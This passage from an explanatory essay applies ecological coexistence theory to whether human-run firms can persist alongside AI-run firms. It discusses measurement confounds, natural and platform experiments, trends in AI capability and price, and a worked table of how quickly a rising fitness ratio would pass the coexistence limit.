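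Other differences between the towns could also distort the comparison. Human-run firms may be rare in a town because its customers need exactly what AI does well. They would then grow slowly there for a reason unrelated to rarity, which would hide some of the stabilization. Counting errors exaggerate the stabilization. If a researcher misses some human-run firms one year and finds them the next, human-run firms appear to grow fastest where they seemed rarest.

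An unexpected event can help separate the effect of AI from existing trends. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses the leak of NovelAI's image generator. The leak cut the cost of making images to nearly zero, and artists and their customers could not have prepared for it. However, it made the same software available to everyone at once, so it didn't by itself make human artists rare in some places while leaving them common in others.

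Ecologists can create that difference by sowing plots with different mixtures of species, as Levine and HilleRisLambers did. According to the NovelAI study, randomized experiments on the market effects of generative AI are infeasible, but an online platform might be able to run a limited one. It could randomly assign cities to three groups, in which customers see mostly human-run sellers, mostly AI-run sellers or an even mixture, and then compare sales per human-run seller across the groups. This would measure how customers respond to rarity, but not how wages or the supply of trained workers respond, since those depend on the whole economy.

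No study seems to have run such a test on human-run and AI-run organizations. Researchers could begin with image marketplaces by checking whether the decline in human-made images slows in categories where few remain. That would only test products, so to test organizations they would also have to find out whether humans or AI make the main decisions at each seller.

### When the fitness ratio keeps moving

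Even a well-designed test could quickly become outdated, because AI capabilities and prices change too fast for the stable averages that the theory assumes. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, every model failed in late 2024, but Claude Opus 4 beat the human benchmark by May 2025. A physical business can be much harder to run, as the real shop and café show.

Broader measures of progress vary widely. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. The first rate multiplies the length by about 17 in a year, and the second by less than 4. METR later corrected some recent measurements down by up to 20%, and it considers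 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Prices are just as uncertain. In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Yet *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies are struggling with the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. If both figures in that title describe the same companies over the same period, those companies' token use grew about 150-fold.

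These rates don't measure how fast the fitness ratio between AI-run and human-run firms is growing. If AI makes up a third of an AI-run firm's costs, making AI free would cut its total costs by only a third. Human-run firms can use the same cheaper and better models, so the ratio rises only if AI-run firms benefit more. Nobody has measured how fast the ratio is changing, or even whether it is rising in most industries.

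If the ratio does rise steadily, it can reach the limit for coexistence quite soon. Chesson's limit is 1/ρ, which is 1.67 when the overlap ρ is 0.6. A ratio that starts at 1.2 and grows by a fraction q each year passes this limit after ln(1.67/1.2)/ln(1 + q) years. The table compares this with a market where the overlap is only 0.3, so the limit is 3.33.

| Annual growth of the fitness ratio | Years to the limit at an overlap of 0.6 | Years to the limit at an overlap of 0.3 |
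| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 33 | 103 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Halving the overlap adds about seven years before the ratio passes the limit if the ratio grows by 10% a year, but less than two if it grows by 50%. Human-run firms would not disappear as soon as the ratio passed the limit, since a population can take years to shrink. They could survive if the ratio levelled off before reaching the limit, as it might if it depended only on the price of computing.

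The same calculation shows how a test can mislead. Suppose the overlap is 0.6, the ratio starts at 1.2 and grows by 10% a year, and human-run firms could grow by 10% a year in an empty market. At the start, a few human-run firms in an AI-filled market would grow by 2.8% a year. After five years, the ratio would be 1.93 and those firms would be shrinking by 1.6% a year. A researcher who averaged the five years of data would find growth of about 0.8% a year and conclude that human-run firms pass the test, even though they had started shrinking more than a year earlier.
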